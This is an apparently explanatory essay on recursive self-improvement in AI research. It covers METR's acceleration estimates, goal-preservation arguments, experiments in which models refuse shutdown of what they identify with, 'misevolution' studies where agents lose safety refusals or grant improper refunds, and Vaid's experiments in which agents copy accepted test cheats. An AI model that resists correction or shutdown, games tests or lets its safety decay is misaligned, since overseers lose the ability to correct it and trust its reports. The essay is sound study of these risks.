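They calculate $\rho$ by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so $\rho$ is 1. They estimate $s$ by comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them, which gives about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute. The threshold for $g$ is therefore $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent.

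Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come at least as quickly, those points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured $g$ directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is

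$$g = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 per cent per point. The product $\rho \times g \times s$ is then 0.56, which is also the value of Burtsev's ratio $R$, so each round of gains would be smaller than the last.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one at a time, using the same logarithmic rates.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
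|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Staff are 2.5 times as productive, not four times | 15% | 6% |
| Research as a whole is 1.7 times as fast | 15% | 3% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The last row, which uses the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, reverses the result. But if algorithms are improving that quickly, research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI's increased use of coding models also suggests that research effort has been growing faster.

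The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are a different model's lead. But the gain per point could have risen recently without the average over 16 points showing it. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the recent gain would be 17 per cent per point, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

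### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Zvi's quotations from the report, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, and about fifteen interviews.

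METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the ECI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 was lower because it left out new models the company had not yet released.

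METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If this means 80 per cent of the extra speed, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

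A new training method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive by comparison. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that it may exaggerate the real improvement.

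METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant.

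Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

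### Does a doubled pace cross the threshold?

METR's figure of 1.9 measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent threshold instead concerns how much each improvement adds to research, and whether that would be enough to keep progress speeding up if outside inputs stopped growing.

Comparing one period before October 2025 with one period after it can't distinguish a one-time boost from feedback that keeps speeding up progress. Suppose AI assistance doubles one laboratory's research effort once and then stays equally helpful. Progress there speeds up at first, then slows as discoveries get harder. In a second laboratory, every new model adds enough research effort to speed up the development of the next one. Both laboratories might report a doubled pace after the first year.

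Outside inputs didn't stay fixed at Anthropic either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but didn't rule out continued growth. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of these inputs, outsiders would need to know how much the company's staff and experimental compute had grown, and how much research each new model added.

The assessment does make the 9 per cent figure look out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- or fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. If those rates applied to Anthropic and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow three times as fast as before to produce METR's 1.9-fold increase in the overall pace. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different sources, but it suggests that AI's contribution has become large.

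METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR made the more limited claim that there is a significant risk that further progress will lead to faster acceleration.

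The feedback through money is also hard to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise with Anthropic's share of the total even if neither company were growing any faster.

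### Strong test results, weaker work

Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests of how well AI models do research tasks, which Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI for GPT-5.5. The models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short research articles. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the graders' requirements on average.

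*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

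The best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so scores may not stay low. The two models that set those best scores have nearly the same ECI, which casts doubt on calculations in which each ECI point adds a fixed amount of help with research.

### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI were making research much faster, discoveries should appear more often. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an increase in public records up to August, using AI agents to collect the data.

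| Field | Change in the public record |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 |
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in all of 2025, 36 by late June 2026 |
| New papers in combinatorics | 377 in January 2026, 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year, with no acceleration |
| Training a small language model quickly | regular progress since September 2025, acceleration unclear |

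The number of known security flaws rose sharply, but the increase was smaller for serious flaws and for those attackers had used. In mathematics, more papers don't necessarily mean more important results. METR also checked well-known lists of problems and found three solved with AI in 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration. That count is already out of date, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI in November settled a problem on three of the lists.

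The result for algorithms bears most directly on the feedback. METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public records, two of which include contributions from AI. In one of those two, an AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23 per cent, which is not unusually large by historical standards.

This doesn't contradict the evidence from inside Anthropic. Companies have good reasons to keep discoveries about training secret, and METR thinks this could explain why the public record shows so little. People may also have spent far more on searching for security flaws than on improving a chess program. It is equally possible that AI is less useful for finding better algorithms than for finding security flaws. The public data can't distinguish between these explanations.

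### Why checkable tasks come first

A reliable verifier lets a model make many attempts at a problem and keep one that works. Without a verifier, the extra attempts may not help. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time and picks one of its attempts at random, its final answer will still be right only 10 per cent of the time.

A system that prefers its own draft to a better one, as Epoch AI's models did, can't improve its work much by writing more drafts. The same weakness affects training. A program can automatically reward faster code, but nobody can write a short test for whether a research question is worth a year's effort.

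Even in programming, a test may cover only part of the job. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Those changes solved the problem that the tests defined, but the maintainers would also have to work with the code afterwards.

Some of the work in AI research is easy to check and some is hard. As an invented example, suppose half of it is easy to check and AI makes that half ten times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 55 per cent of the original time, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. AI that beats experts on many tests but can't do a researcher's whole job could therefore still nearly double a laboratory's pace.

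In this example, doing the checkable half instantly would raise the total speed-up only from 1.8 to 2. Further acceleration would have to come from the other half, where AI would need to get better at choosing questions, designing experiments and recognising which results matter.

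## Does the loop determine where it ends?

If the feedback in AI research became strong enough to sustain itself, at least for a while, AI would find better algorithms at an accelerating rate. We couldn't tell from that alone which of its other abilities were growing, or how it would behave as they grew.

### Which abilities grow?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. An AI that kept getting better at making models cheaper to train could sustain the loop without becoming better at running a hospital.

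Broad capabilities might still grow, because better algorithms can help with almost anything. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI $b$ per cent better at broad tasks. If $b$ stays the same, broad capabilities accelerate whenever the algorithms do. If $b$ shrinks as the algorithms improve, they may not. The condition for them to accelerate is

$$E + q > 1$$

Here $E$ is the total elasticity of algorithmic discovery, and $q$ is the percentage change in $b$ for each 1 per cent improvement in the algorithms. Improvement in the algorithms themselves can accelerate only if $E$ is above 1.

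With invented values of $E = 1.2$ and $q = -0.3$, the sum is 0.9. By the time the algorithms are ten times as efficient, they are improving 58 per cent faster than at the start, but broad capabilities are growing 21 per cent more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if practical fields lack the data that AI needs to learn them.

They admit that the division is too clean. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It could also spread to fields where data are scarce if, for example, an AI optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from very few examples. But they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

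Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is consistent with AI lacking broad capabilities, but slow adoption could explain it just as well.

### Would a self-improving system protect its goals?

A system that can rewrite itself might also be able to change its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless their designers counteract this tendency. A machine whose goal is to win at chess will win more games if its future versions keep that goal, so it has a reason to reject a rewrite that would replace it.

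Omohundro also expected such systems to make their goals more precise. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), he gave the example of a chess program that must also play draughts and decide how much each game matters. A utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, would settle this.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. Its example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, the agent can replace its goal with one that always counts as fully achieved. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its goal, but only 5 if it stops caring about winning. Its choice then depends on how it evaluates the future.

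| How the agent evaluates the change | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play worse | 60 | 5 |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing this | 60 | 60 |
| By whichever goal it will have afterwards | 60 | 100 |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. "Harmless" here means only that the agent won't undermine its own goal. If the designers gave it the wrong goal, the same reasoning would lead it to resist their attempts to correct it.

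The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent must protect its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. She therefore never neglects a goal she has.

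A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and has to keep that goal to get one. This seems right if wanting a blue wall means caring about how the wall ends up. The paper accepts that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, for example because people built it to care about the future as they do. The paper's argument therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent would protect its goals, but it doesn't show that the systems people build would abandon theirs.

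### What if there is no fixed goal to protect?

Omohundro's argument fits a program with an explicit utility function. A language model has no goal written in its code. Training gives it many tendencies, and the prompt can affect which of them appear. Such a model may have nothing that works like a single fixed goal. If so, the argument doesn't establish what the model would protect.

Experiments can help answer this question. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) taught separate versions of five open models that "I" refers to the model's weights, the running program, the family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these five things while keeping the rest, and asked the model whether it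 approved.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Increase in refusals to let that thing end (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The running program | 52 |
| Its weights | 45 |
| Its family of models | 27 |
| Its preferences | 24 |
| Its goal | 8 |

The models became more protective of the thing they had learned to identify with, and often less protective of the others. Those that learned to identify with their goal changed the least in this test. In another test, where only some features could carry over to a new deployment, they ranked their goal first 46 percentage points more often than the untrained models did.

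A model trained to identify with its weights also became more willing to be shut down if an identical copy would take over. It approved the shutdown 74 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when an unrelated model would replace it. Models that could choose how to build a successor tended to make it a continuation of themselves.

These are choices in written scenarios, and a model might act differently if it really controlled its successor. Still, they suggest that what a model protects depends on its training, and that designers may influence this unintentionally. A system without a fixed goal may be no safer. If nothing in the system protects its good behaviour, a change that improves one skill could accidentally damage that behaviour.

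### When better performance brings worse behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage from changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps an agent follows). In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, they use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful behaviour.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its prompt. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the sequence of steps that did best on ordinary programming tasks. The table shows how often each system refused harmful requests.

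| What the system changed | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Refusals after a simple fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and chose the best. But when the task was harmful, the "best" attempt could be the one with the most complete malicious code. The score that guided the search measured only programming, so nothing kept the refusal rate from falling. The fix was to add a safety instruction to the selection step. For the memory agent, the fix was to tell the model to treat stored lessons as references and make its own decision.

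The memory result is striking, but its cause is uncertain. The comparison agent had no stored strategies, so the result could reflect learning from the agent's own experience, the addition of coding advice to the prompt, or both.

Changing models' weights through Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets and solves its own programming puzzles, also reduced their share of safe responses to harmful requests. The share fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the practice data contained no openly harmful material. Extra safety training raised one model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

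Damage through memory can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a customer-service agent and its users. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it abruptly got worse. In the previous ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had learned from this that refunds please customers. This lesson correctly predicted ratings, but following it was bad for the company.

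To see how widespread the problem was, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback. Given these memories, several leading models put good feedback ahead of the interests of users or the company in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none did so without them. The result shows that capable models may follow such lessons, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would acquire them, because the researchers designed the memories to be misleading.

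Shao and colleagues found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in about 65 per cent of 25 security tests. The agents also accepted at least 92 per cent of 371 outside programs containing hidden malicious code. Warning one model to check for danger raised its refusal rate from 7 to 69 per cent. The researchers didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves in this part of the study, so it can't show that self-improvement made them less safe.

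### How one accepted cheat spreads

Many self-improving systems keep a record of work that passed a test so that later agents can learn from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when the record includes a cheat, in 17 experiments involving about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out the test's inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. In some conditions, agents could also read their teammates' earlier programs, which the system labelled "accepted" if they had passed.

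Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. A follow-up traced the increase to a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The table shows how often agents cheated in several later conditions.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated (%) |
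|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4 |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94 |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20 |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82 |

Agents seem to have treated the reviewer's acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it, and they often mentioned the acceptance when explaining their choice. But they could also learn from the record how to pass a test that code that didn't cheat always failed, which may be why some copied a cheat even after the reviewer had rejected it.

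Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds.

It is less clear whether the habit lasted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

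The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so changing only what a system's agents can read could make it behave very differently. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting harm if it entered a permanent memory or a training set. Vaid mainly recommends labeling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Having experts approve each change could serve the same purpose, but the rejected work might also have to be hidden.

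### Should people stay in the loop?

Designers have to decide how much of the work to hand over to AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that aiming to remove people from AI research is a mistake. They propose "co-improvement", in which people and AI choose problems, design experiments and study failures together, and both become more capable.

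They argue that this would be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and researchers made past breakthroughs only after many failed attempts. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the research at every step and notice if the AI was pursuing a badly specified goal. They want developers to measure how well models collaborate on research and train them to collaborate better, as developers already do for coding.

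Weston and Foerster's position paper doesn't test the claim about speed, which also depends on people having something to add. They expect AI to eventually surpass people on every measure, and a laboratory that still keeps people involved after that may be at a disadvantage.

The pressure to remove people from AI research could grow as the AI does its part faster. Suppose one cycle of research takes nine days of AI work and 21 days of human direction and checking. Removing people would make the cycle about three times as fast. If the AI's part shrinks to one day and the human part stays the same, removing people would make it 22 times as fast. A laboratory whose rivals had removed people would find it harder and harder to wait for human direction and checking.

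Similarly, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that the process gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. He says full autonomy is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

People could also stay in the loop in name only. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares these people to a judge deciding whether to release a defendant whom an opaque program has labelled high-risk. If judges already hesitate to overrule a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers might find it much harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument about how to build an even more capable AI.

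### What would the parties be choosing?

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the participants had different outcomes in mind, if the process really took off:

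- AI becomes far better at digital tasks, such as hacking and proving theorems, but acts on the physical world only through existing channels.
- AI runs factories and robots on its own, but people can still follow its reasoning.
- AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp, so they see the world changing without understanding why, and can't give useful feedback.

Conitzer says that there is no clear framework for judging which outcome is likely. This matters for any list of safety conditions because better computer security would help a great deal with the first outcome and perhaps very little with the last. Conitzer also doesn't think that handing alignment research to AI avoids the problem. If the system's aims are unacceptable when people step away, they will have no further chance to correct them.

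Conitzer also analyses the decision to start as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries. Each gains 1 by starting its own process, and every process does both parties expected damage of $r$. If $n$ parties start, one party's payoff is

$$\text{payoff} = s - rn$$

where $s$ is 1 if that party starts and 0 if it doesn't.

| Damage per process ($r$) | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
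|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Starting changes a party's own payoff by $1 - r$, whatever the other does. When $r$ is 0.25, both start and both benefit. When $r$ is 0.75, each still does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise to hold back isn't enough to escape it. A penalty would have to be greater than 0.25 to deter a party from starting. When $r$ is 1.5, even a party that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

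The result changes if one process is as dangerous as two, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. With $r$ at 1.5, a party then gets −0.5 if it starts, whether or not the other does, and −1.5 if it holds back while the other starts. If neither starts, both get 0. Each party should therefore do what it expects the other to do, so two parties with the same fears could either both start or both hold back. Conitzer suggests that they might both start, even though this is worse for both, because companies are so used to pushing ahead with less dangerous kinds of AI.

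The game can help locate a disagreement but can't settle it, because the result depends on $r$, and nobody can estimate $r$ well without knowing which outcomes are likely.

### Company promises and outside limits

OpenAI's published position is that it should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can do so safely. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in September that it was not happening, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He said OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems that it couldn't adequately safeguard. The company still aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision.

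OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks progress could continue at its current pace into recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader measures were needed. Broader measures make sense if the situation resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, because one company's restraint lowers the total risk but doesn't remove its rivals' reason to continue. Lehane calls for mandatory national rules and compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop.

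The promise leaves a lot to judgement. "Safely" has no agreed threshold, and Lehane acknowledges that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules. Supervision can also mean anything from choosing each experiment to reading a summary at the end.

Companies don't control the pace alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more computing power, such delays could slow the feedback loop itself. Other limits apply once a model exists. Conitzer quotes Favaro and Clark's argument that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold an election early. Favaro and Clark expect most people to experience change only as fast as these bottlenecks allow, even if research inside a laboratory is much faster.

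Cunningham and colleagues also warn that laws, regulators and democratic procedures could lag behind a sudden acceleration. That would leave less time to install safeguards and give whoever has the best AI a large temporary advantage.

### Do strong incentives make the route unimportant?

One could reply that superintelligence is likely in any case, and that all these choices affect only when it arrives. More capable AI brings profit, military strength and scientific prestige, so if one company pauses or one country forbids the work, others will continue it.

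The argument is fairly strong as a prediction about capability. Even Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. But the argument assumes incentives stay the same. In Conitzer's game, starting can go from the best choice to the worst if the expected damage changes, or if what each party expects of the other changes. A law that made companies pay for the harm they cause would also change the payoffs.

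It is weaker as a prediction about how the resulting AI would behave. Competition rewards systems that pass their customers' tests, whether they pass honestly or by cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 96 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when they saw one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, though another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model. Whatever the cause, two companies competing to sell programming agents had produced models that behaved in opposite ways on the same problems.
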